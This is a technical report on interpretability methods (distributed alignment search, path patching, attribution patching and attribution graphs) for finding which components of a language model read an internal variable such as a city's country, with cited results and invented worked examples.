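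Another way to find a candidate representation is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher then looks for features that are active when the text implies France. The autoencoder learns its dictionary without reference to the questions, so the dictionary isn't fitted to the desired result. But the method works well only if the dictionary happens to have a feature, or a small group of them, for the variable. It could instead have one feature for French cities and another for French food, and an edit to the first would miss the second. The rebuilt vector also never quite matches the original, so some of the information may be in the part that the autoencoder leaves out.

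### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that searches directly for the part of a vector that changes the answer. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, needs a base text, such as one that implies France, and a source text that implies Japan. If their vectors at the chosen layer are h_base and h_source, the edited vector is

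h′ = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The k columns of the matrix P are orthogonal unit vectors. Multiplying the difference between the source and base vectors by Pᵀ gives its component along each column, and multiplying by P turns these components back into a vector. The edited vector therefore matches the source within the chosen subspace and the base in all directions orthogonal to it. When k is 1, P is a single unit vector d and the formula becomes h_base + d (d · (h_source − h_base)).

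With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts P until the edited network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts, here "Tokyo" to the question about the capital. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Researchers originally had to choose k by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it. A subspace that is too small may miss part of the value, and one that is too large may include other variables. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, larger features generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

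The method assumes that the internal vector can be transformed into perpendicular parts, one for each variable, plus a remainder that doesn't matter (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. They found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with accuracies up to 100%, while the best search over whole neurons reached 60%. The subspace for the first pair did not break down further into the identities of the objects. In a second experiment, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another, for example when "taxi" is replaced with "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, again with 100%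 accuracy. But a further search divided it almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the subspace was storing the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. Similarly, a subspace that seems to hold the country could turn out to store the city.

The search can also find a direction that produces an effect the network doesn't normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a toy example in which an input x sets three internal values to (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0, so the output normally depends on x only through the third. Suppose we run the network on x = 0 and replace the component along the direction halfway between the first two values with the one from x = 1. The two runs' internal values differ by (1, 0, 1), so the swap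 adds (½, ½, 0). The output rises by 2 × ½ = 1, just as it would if x had changed to 1, even though the third value stays the same. One check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and repeat the swap. Here that leaves only the second value, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a related problem across fourteen language models. They used DAS in the usual way to train a single direction at the last vector before the output. In 1,103 of 1,168 cases, changing the vector along that direction moved the answer further than replacing the entire vector did. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect, so the search tends to choose a direction between the one along which the vector changes and the one that the output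 reads. The excess remained when they tested on new examples of the same kind. Training the direction to match the effect of full replacement mostly removed it, leaving a median difference of 3%. In six smaller models, DAS also had effects at 4,300 places inside the network where replacing the entire vector had no significant positive effect.

Network B shows how this could distort a test of sharing. Suppose that z changes sign and we train a single direction to have the largest possible effect on the first reader. The best direction is halfway between u₁ and u, which works out as

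d = (3u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/√12

A real change of country takes every reader's input from z to −z. The swap along d takes the first reader to −2z and the other three to 0, so it affects all the answers even though no two readers share a direction. Training towards the real effect on the first question alone can't distinguish one private copy from the bundle of four, because swapping along either u₁ or u takes the first reader to exactly −z.

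Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of replacing the whole vector at the same place and reporting it beside the learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, the excess isn't evidence about what the network normally does there, so where full replacement has no effect, none of the learned effect is evidence. Differences of means don't have this problem, because their total effect was 0.88 times that of full replacement, excluding one task where the comparison doesn't apply.

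By *RAVEL*'s standard, DAS still did better than the simpler methods. The scores below are averages of Cause and Iso for the model Llama2-7B.

| Method | New cities and other entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained to leave other answers alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

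The comparison favours DAS somewhat, because DAS is trained on the kind of swap the benchmark scores. *SAEBench* (2025) gives sparse autoencoders a similar advantage in its version of the test by learning which of their features to transfer from Tokyo to Paris.

None of the five supervised methods cleanly separated a city's country from its language, although DAS separated language from continent when trained to do so. A shared country value would explain the failure, but so would two representations that overlap too much for these methods to separate.

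A difference of means over varied cues is a sensible first candidate for a test of sharing, because it is not fitted to the answers. The representation that DAS finds when trained on a single question is a useful second candidate, if the researcher also measures the effect of replacing the whole vector. If the two candidates give different results on the reserved questions, the first may combine several separate copies of the variable, or the second may be an artefact of DAS training.

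### A value that is present but not sent on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide a clear example of how a well-chosen variable and an accurate probe can still point to the wrong place. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. For example, 500 in base 16 has the digits 1, 15 and 4, because 500 = 1 × 256 + 15 × 16 + 4. For position 1, the formula divides 500 by 16 to get 31.25, rounds down to 31 and takes the remainder after division by 16, which is 15.

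The formula suggests which intermediate values to look for: first B^D, then the quotient N / B^D, then the rounded quotient. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting points on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base held out of training.

Linear probes found all the intermediate values in a plausible order. At the token for D, which came after N and B in the prompt, a probe recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 at layer 0 and both quotients with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer was most readable near the end of the network, at the output positions. A linear prediction from N, B and D reached only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients, so the probes weren't just reading the inputs. But much of this information was already readable in untrained networks of the same design,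 in some cases almost as well as after training.

If the networks follow the formula, the output positions might read the quotient from the D token. Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to that token. Blocking it from layer 2 onwards left accuracy at 91%, while blocking it from layer 1 onwards cut accuracy to 35%. The output positions therefore relied heavily on what they read from the D token in layer 1, even though the quotients were most readable slightly later.

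The decisive experiment changed only what the output positions read from the D token, replacing it with what they would have read there in another prompt. The other prompt differed in only one of N, B and D, and always had a different answer. The quotient depends on all three, so if the output positions were using it, changing any one of them should have affected the answer. When the other prompt had a different N or B, the networks always gave the original answer. When it had a different D, they gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The D token therefore supplied the output with the requested position, but with no information about the quotient that affected the answer.

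Darade and Thorat then searched for a small set of attention connections that could preserve most of the network's accuracy. With about 20% of the candidate connections kept, the network still answered 93.4% of held-out examples correctly. In this smaller set, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes and came together only there.

Darade and Thorat did not work out how those output positions combine the three inputs, so the positions might still compute the quotient themselves. The networks were also small and learned only one task. But a researcher who chose the quotient direction at the D token as a candidate because of its R² of 0.96 would have edited a value that the output positions don't take from that token.

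## Tracing the readers with path patching

Darade and Thorat's decisive experiment changed only what the output positions read from one token. It was a form of path patching, a method for measuring how much one part of a network depends on what another part sends it. When the sending part is a candidate representation, researchers can use path patching to find which components read it and which answers each one affects.

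### Activation patching

Path patching grew out of a simpler procedure, activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the score of "Paris" rises and the score of "Rome" falls, that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component. The swaps in the previous section were also activation patching, but most were restricted to one direction or subspace.

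The raw score that a model gives a token is its logit, and the usual measure M is the difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put it on a common scale:

share restored = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

The clean prompt is the one whose answer the patch should restore, and the corrupted prompt is the one that receives the patch. A share of 0 means the patch restored none of the difference, and 1 means it restored all of it.

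Activation patching can't identify the readers, because overwriting a vector affects everything that comes after it. If changing France to Japan in the middle of a network changes its answers about the capital, language and continent, three components may each have read the country, or one may have read it and passed it on to the rest.

### Following a single path

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate such cases. They wanted to know how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their procedure needs a sender, a receiver, an original prompt and an alternative prompt, and it runs the model four times:

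1. Run the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the alternative prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the alternative prompt and freeze every other attention head at its value from step 1. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen, but give the receiver the input recorded in step 3. Measure how much the answer changes.

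Freezing the other heads in step 3 stops the sender from influencing the receiver through them. In step 4, the receiver's changed output can affect the answer by any route.

An attention head can be a receiver through its query, key or value. The query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies. Wang and colleagues first found three heads that copy a name to the output, then searched for heads that affect the queries of those three. They found four earlier heads that reduce the three heads' attention to "John".

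The researchers' full account included 26 heads. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter. The researchers feed the alternative prompt to all the other paths, and if the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. They score it by

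proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

where AUE is the average change in the output when only the supposedly unimportant paths get the alternative prompt, and ATE is the average change when every path gets it.

One test used heads in a small two-layer model that continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting "athan" after "N" if "Nathan" has already appeared. The standard account of these well-studied heads includes only a few paths and explained 28% of their effect. Adding paths from neighbouring tokens, and others for one head's tendency to repeat any earlier word, raised this to 73.5%, so the heads were reading much more than the standard account included.

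To measure a single path, we can compare its effect with the effect of changing the whole prompt. For sender s, receiver r and question q,

share(r, q) = (M_q − M_q[s→r]) / (M_q − M_q[all])

M_q is the normal logit difference, M_q[s→r] is the difference after patching only the path from s to r, and M_q[all] is the difference when the entire text implies the other country.

### A table of receivers by questions

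Wang and colleagues started from one answer and worked backwards to its senders. To measure fan-out, a researcher can instead fix the sender and vary the receivers and the questions. The sender is the candidate representation, such as the France direction at the token "Marseille". Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can patch the direct path from this direction to a receiver by adding the Japan value minus the France value only to what that receiver reads from the token.

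Suppose the question is about the capital, and the logit of "Paris" is normally 6 higher than that of "Tokyo" but 4 lower when the text implies Japan. The total effect is then 10. If giving "Japan" only to a group of heads X changes the difference from 6 to −1.8, the path to X carries (6 + 1.8)/10 = 78% of the effect. The table below shows invented results for three networks, each with three groups of heads that might read the country.

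| Network | Receiver given "Japan" | Capital | Language | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | X | 78% | 2% | 1% |
| D | Y | 1% | 74% | 3% |
| D | Z | 2% | 0% | 81% |
| D | X, Y and Z | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| E | X | 76% | 79% | 72% |
| E | Y | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| E | Z | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| E | X, Y and Z | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| F | X | 77% | 1% | 2% |
| F | Y | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| F | Z | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| F | X, Y and Z | 80% | 4% | 5% |

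Network D has one source and three separate readers. The same edit affects all three answers, each through different heads, as we would expect from a shared country variable.

In network E, nearly all of the effect passes through a single reader, X. X may be a head that moves the country from "Marseille" to the end of the prompt, where other components use it. The researcher should then make X's output the sender and fill in a new table for the components after it. If those components give a pattern like D's, the fan-out happens one step later. But X may instead have looked up "Paris", "French" and "Europe" together, in which case later components read three answers that X has already computed.

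In network F, the candidate affects only the capital answer. The language and continent answers also change when the country in the text changes, so their information about the country comes from somewhere else. If a second candidate, found with the language question, gave 75% for language through Y and almost nothing in the other columns, that would be good evidence that the capital and language answers have separate sources.

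However, network B from earlier in the report could also produce D's pattern if the chosen direction combines B's private copies, so the researcher still has to edit parts of the direction separately.

The table also needs a column for a control question, such as the capital of Ana's home country. The total effect on that question should be about zero, which makes the share meaningless, so it is better to report the change in logits.

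*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) compares heads across several decisions made by Qwen3-14B, a language model that read hospital summaries and wrote diagnosis codes such as N18.9 one character at a time. Saha Roy measured which of the model's 1,600 heads mattered for the first letter, for later characters, and for the character that separates a code from a similar one mentioned earlier. One head ranked first for all three, while others ranked high for only one. Removing the top eight heads for the first letter reduced the model's preference for the letter it wrote by 62%, and copying their outputs into the model's run on another patient's summary restored 67% of it.

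That experiment compares heads, so it doesn't show that the three decisions use a common variable. Saha Roy did test what some heads read. One head attended to the earlier mention of the similar code, and blocking that attention removed the head's whole effect on the decision.

### What to replace, along which path, in what units

The simplest replacement is zero, but this value is arbitrary and a component may never produce it. Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results, so they used an average over similar sentences, which removes the information that varies between those sentences and keeps what they share. Resampling uses the activation from another random prompt. A counterfactual replacement uses the activation from a prompt that differs only in the variable under test.

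The choice of intervention affects which heads seem to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completes with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the number's vector along only one head's path reduced this to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for another. Substituting a different number instead left the rates at 88.0% and 88.3%. The two heads probably respond to whether a number is present, so a test that swaps one number for another doesn't detect them. Swapping France for Japan similarly misses components that respond only to whether the text mentions a country. It also gives a specific new answer to check for, which an average or a zero does not.

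A researcher also has to define "direct." Wang and colleagues froze attention heads in step 3 but let the MLPs recompute, so their direct path from one head to another could pass through any MLP in between. If an MLP neuron looks up the capital and a later head copies the result, the later head would be identified as a reader of the country. To find the neuron, a researcher has to freeze the MLPs as well and treat them as receivers. Researchers can distinguish a reader from a component downstream of it by starting with all routes and then blocking them in stages.

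The size of the units can also create a false common reader. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected important parts of five language models for six tasks, then switched off the parts selected for one task and measured accuracy on all six. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, under one of the two selection methods, switching off a task's own set lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's set. When the units were single neurons, the difference was far larger. But the important neurons varied so much between prompts that those recurring in at least half of the prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's set.

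If the receivers in the table were whole MLP layers, most rows would probably affect every question, much like X in network E. The questions might still not share a reader, because an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons that can each do something different. If the receivers were single neurons, a reader that consists of many neurons might appear as dozens of tiny effects. A direction in the receiver's input is a reasonable middle option, but the researcher has to find it first, which involves all the difficulties of finding the sender.

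### Estimating the table with gradients

Exact path patching is slow. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, and each needs its own test. Edge attribution patching estimates them all together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to select the most important connections for a task. For a connection from sender u to receiver v, the estimated change in the answer is

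(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

where z_u and z′_u are the sender's outputs on the original and alternative prompts. The gradient ∇_v M measures how quickly the logit difference changes as v's input changes. Two forward runs and one backward pass through the network provide these numbers for every connection.

A table of 1,000 receivers by 12 questions has 12,000 cells for each prompt, and exact patching needs at least one run per cell. With a fixed sender, one backward pass per question estimates the cells for all 1,000 receivers, so 12 backward passes and a few forward runs cover the table.

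The estimate assumes that the answer changes linearly with the input, which is often false. Suppose a reader receives a signal t and adds the smaller of t and 1 to the answer's score. If t is 2 on the original text and 0 on the alternative, the reader's contribution falls from 1 to 0, a true change of −1. But the gradient at t = 2 is 0, because the contribution stays at 1 whenever t is above 1, so edge attribution patching would estimate no effect.

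Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several mixtures of the two prompts. With five evenly spaced steps, the gradients at t = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the change of −2 gives −0.8, which is much closer to the true effect. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the connections selected by this version reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those selected by the plain version, but the method took roughly five times the computation. It also works when the measure is KL divergence, a distance between the original and patched output distributions. The plain version fails there because this distance has zero gradient at the original prompt.

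Syed and colleagues compared the plain estimates with exact patching in a small model and found a weak match, with an R² of 0.27. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, made the same comparison for single components in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The error on the five components with the largest true effects varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects across fourteen pairs of model and task. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

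Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change, so looking at the patched component alone doesn't reveal it. They suggest a warning score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

δ is the change in the component's activation, H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, and Δ̂ is the gradient estimate. The numerator measures the curvature of the response. In one model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

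Adding the curvature term to the estimate in five small steps reduced the error for the name-completion task on Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 3.5%. The correction helped much less with factual recall, which includes the country questions. Across the five models tested on factual recall, errors ranged from 42% to 69% before the correction and from 32% to 64% after it. These tests replaced a word with a random one, so a closely matched change from France to Japan might give better results.

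Another solution is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a component's estimated effect tends to recur across prompts for the same task. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in estimated average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. Saha Roy used gradients only to choose candidate heads, then tested those heads exactly. This is probably the most sensible approach for a fan-out table too, if some low-ranked receivers are also tested exactly to estimate how many real readers the gradients missed.

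On *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that gradient methods and methods that learn which connections to keep were the best at locating the components a task needs. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients has the best average score on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition built on MIB, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

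These scores measure whether the selected connections can reproduce the model's answers on one task while the researchers replace everything else. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that the type of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods. A good score doesn't mean a method has found every reader. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide by majority vote. If there are five, any three can reproduce the answer, so a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set would miss two readers.

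### Reading the weights

A researcher can also look for readers without running any prompts. For a neuron, the dot product between its input weights and the France direction gives the strength of the connection. For an attention head, the researcher multiplies the direction by the head's query, key or value weights.

Wang and colleagues used weights to check what their name-copying heads do. They took the vector for a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's value and output weights, and converted the result into token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation assumes that the head attends entirely to the name. The head's queries and keys determine whether it does so in a particular sentence, so they also examined its attention.

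A component can have a strong weight on the value without using it on a given input. Suppose a neuron reads the stream x = 4d + η from the start of this report, where d stands for France, and outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its input weights have a dot product of 0.9 with d, it receives 3.6 from France. But if η contributes −6, the total is −2.4, so the neuron stays off whether or not France is removed. A second neuron with a dot product of only 0.2 receives 0.8 from France. If η contributes 1, this neuron is active, and removing France changes its output.

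Weights can mislead in other ways. Features overlap in superposition, so a neuron that responds to French cooking might have a moderate dot product with the France direction even if its function doesn't depend on the country. A reader can also have almost no direct connection to the France direction if an earlier component has converted the value to another format.

Still, weights can reveal connections that the researcher's prompts don't use. If a neuron is strongly connected to the France direction but inactive in every test about capitals and languages, the researcher can look for texts that activate it and add a question based on them to the table.

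### Errors that come from the method

Patching can put a network into a state that no text would produce. Zhang and Nanda found that random noise made a GPT-2 head that normally supports the right answer appear to work against it. A well-matched counterfactual avoids the noise, but path patching still gives one reader "Japan" while all the others receive "France". A component that compares the two might react to the conflict. The illusion described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* can also occur here, so it again helps to compare the direction's effect with that of the sender's entire vector.

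Paths also interact, so the shares in a column needn't add up to the effect of patching them all. Suppose either of two readers is enough to produce "Paris". Giving "Japan" to only one of them does nothing, because the other still receives "France", so the table shows zero for both even though both read the country. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, have a similar effect. If the answer needs both readers, changing either one may produce the full effect, and the two shares could add up to more than 100%.

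Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering the direction of the patch in such cases. Copying from the altered run into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two readers is enough on its own, patching one has no effect in the first test and a large effect in the second. If both are needed, the results are reversed. Patching pairs of receivers would also reveal this, but 1,000 receivers make almost 500,000 pairs.

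With so many receivers, some will have large effects for reasons unrelated to the question. Saha Roy repeated the measurement at points in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, treating a random letter as the answer. The procedure still picked out 309 heads with a positive effect and 282 with a negative one, so Saha Roy subtracted each head's effect at these points before ranking the heads. For the country table, the control questions can provide a similar baseline.

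Finally, the results depend on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so probabilities can make one of several equal contributions look decisive. They prefer logit differences, but these can also mislead. In the earlier example, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Tokyo" was 6 normally and −4 for Japan. A patch that only destroyed the country information might make the two logits equal, and the formula would then give (6 − 0)/10 = 60% even though the reader had received nothing about Japan. Recording the two logits separately helps to catch this, because damage should lower "Paris" without raising "Tokyo" much relative to other capitals.

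## Tracing the readers with attribution graphs

A path-patching table covers only the receivers that a researcher chose to include, often whole heads or layers. An attribution graph instead contains the features active on one prompt, with estimates of how much each one contributes to the others and to the answer. A researcher can find the France feature in the graph and follow its outgoing edges to possible readers.

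### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

The first step is to train a transcoder, a network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder splits up a vector that the model has already computed, whereas a transcoder imitates the computation itself. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

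a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the prediction error and penalises feature activity, so most features stay off. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token.

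Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts excluded the tokens that the original predicted most confidently.

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt to match the original model more closely. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. They also add an error node at each token and layer to correct the transcoder's error. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

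With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input. The weight includes routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not routes through other features, which have edges of their own.

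For example, suppose a France feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of a Paris feature, which raises the score of "Paris". The edge between them has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature adds 3 and everything else adds a total of −1, the Paris feature's input is 4. This is above its threshold of 3, so it is active. Without the France feature, its input would be 2 and it would be inactive.

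One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the answer is the sum over all paths between them. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influences are the entries of

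A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default pruning settings keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes about nine nodes in ten. This can hide readers. On a question about the capital of France, the France feature may also activate a feature for the French language, which reads the country but has little influence on "Paris", so pruning tends to remove it. To measure fan-out, a researcher should also look at the France feature's outgoing edges before pruning.

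The researcher then groups related features by hand into "supernodes" and tests the resulting account on the original model. A typical test sets a group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, holds the altered MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and recomputes the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed in these tests, so if the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, inhibiting A will reduce B almost by construction. Checking whether the change continues from B to a third feature and to the answer is more informative.

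### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which activated features that raise "Austin". A second path ran from "capital" to features for naming a capital, and then to "Austin". A third ran from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

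The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas group became less active, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the group for naming a capital but left the Texas group largely unchanged.

They then built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, Haiku output "Sacramento". Similar swaps sometimes needed a stronger injection when the inserted features didn't represent a US state.

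This is good evidence that the capital answer depends on an intermediate value for the state. The features come from a transcoder, which may not match the original model's computation. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the original model itself answers "Sacramento", and that a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects the original doesn't show. One weakness is that the California features came from a prompt that also asked for a capital, so some of them might carry information about Sacramento.

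Other researchers have found the same pattern in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. A 2025 review by researchers from five organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) describes a graph in which Texas features lead to Austin features, again alongside shortcuts from Dallas.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested swaps between all 50 states in Gemma-2-2B. They grouped features automatically by recording which words in a few short prompts activated each one. Of 2,450 swaps, 72.8% produced the new state's capital. Swaps using random features, matched for number and layer, succeeded 0.7% of the time. Swaps using features chosen only for their influence in the graph, matched for total influence, succeeded 4.2% of the time.

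The 72.8% figure is generous. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the features for the city, the state and the capital, adjusted the strength if the default failed, and counted the best result. With all three groups at the default strength, 31.4% of swaps succeeded. Many combinations included features for the capital, which could change the answer even if the state features had no effect. Testing whether the answer depends on the state requires swapping the state features alone.

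All of these experiments use questions about the capital, so they can't establish fan-out. Haiku might use a separate Texas representation for questions about time zones, as in network F in the path-patching table.

### Comparing graphs for several questions

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. A feature that raises the probability of "French" is often inactive when the question is about the capital. The graph for that question then has no edge to the feature, even if it is strongly connected to the feature that represents the value. Finding the features that read a value therefore takes graphs from several prompts.

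A researcher can begin each prompt with the same text about Marseille and end it with a different question. The France features at "Marseille" are then identical in every graph, so finding them in all the graphs is not evidence of sharing. The researcher has to compare the features' outgoing edges and their total influence on each answer. If the representation is shared, the same features should substantially influence every answer, though the readers can differ from question to question.

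At the end of the prompt, however, the question can affect which features are active. If the same France feature is active there across questions, it is a good candidate for a shared representation. If each question activates a different France feature there, the network may be making private copies after it reads the question.

Varied descriptions of France also help here, because a feature for Marseille would no longer appear if the text were about Lyon.

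Grouping features can make a variable look shared in such a comparison even when it isn't. The invented results below give each feature's share of the total influence on three answers.

| Feature at "Marseille" | Capital | Language | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| France feature 1 | 41% | 2% | 1% |
| France feature 2 | 1% | 38% | 3% |
| France feature 3 | 2% | 1% | 36% |
| All three as one group | 44% | 41% | 40% |

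Each feature helps answer one question, but the group seems to help answer all three. As in network B, swapping the whole group would change every answer, so the researcher has to report the features separately and swap them one at a time.

This is a danger because grouping depends on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues group features by the shared property that matters for their claim, and sometimes include a feature that also responds to unrelated things. For example, three of their features respond to different forms of the word "digital", but only its first letter matters when the model writes an acronym.

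A successful swap doesn't show that the grouping was right, either, because very different sets of features can pass the test almost equally often. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic groups with groups made by a person. When they replaced each of the other 49 states with Texas, the model produced "Austin" for 40 states using the automatic groups and 38 using the human ones. But the automatic method amplified about 97 features per swap on average, and the human one amplified four. When they shuffled the labels on the human groups, no swap succeeded, so the labels did carry information.

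Choosing among subsets of features also made a large difference. In an early version of the experiment, the 200 most influential features inherited the automatic labels as a control, and the researchers could pick the best labelled subset for each swap. The control seemed to work for 82% of the states, but for only 2% when they had to use all 200 features together. In a test of fan-out, the researcher should therefore use one set of features for every question, rather than the best subset for each.

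A transcoder may also make the opposite error and split one variable into several narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. If the variable for France is split this way, separate rows in the table might correspond to one shared representation in the original model.

### Connections that hold across prompts

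As with neurons, a researcher can look for readers among a transcoder's features by comparing weights instead of running prompts. For a source feature s and a later target feature t, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight as

V(s→t) = (sum of s's output vectors at the layers before t) · (t's input weights)

A large positive virtual weight means that the source would strongly raise the target's input if both were active at the same token. In principle, sorting a France feature's virtual weights would list its possible readers at once.

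Features in superposition overlap, which adds a lot of interference to the list. For a feature in the 18-layer model that raises the probability of game names, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. In a larger sample, a sizeable share of the strongest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Those connections probably have no effect on the model's normal behaviour.

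Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

V(s→t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

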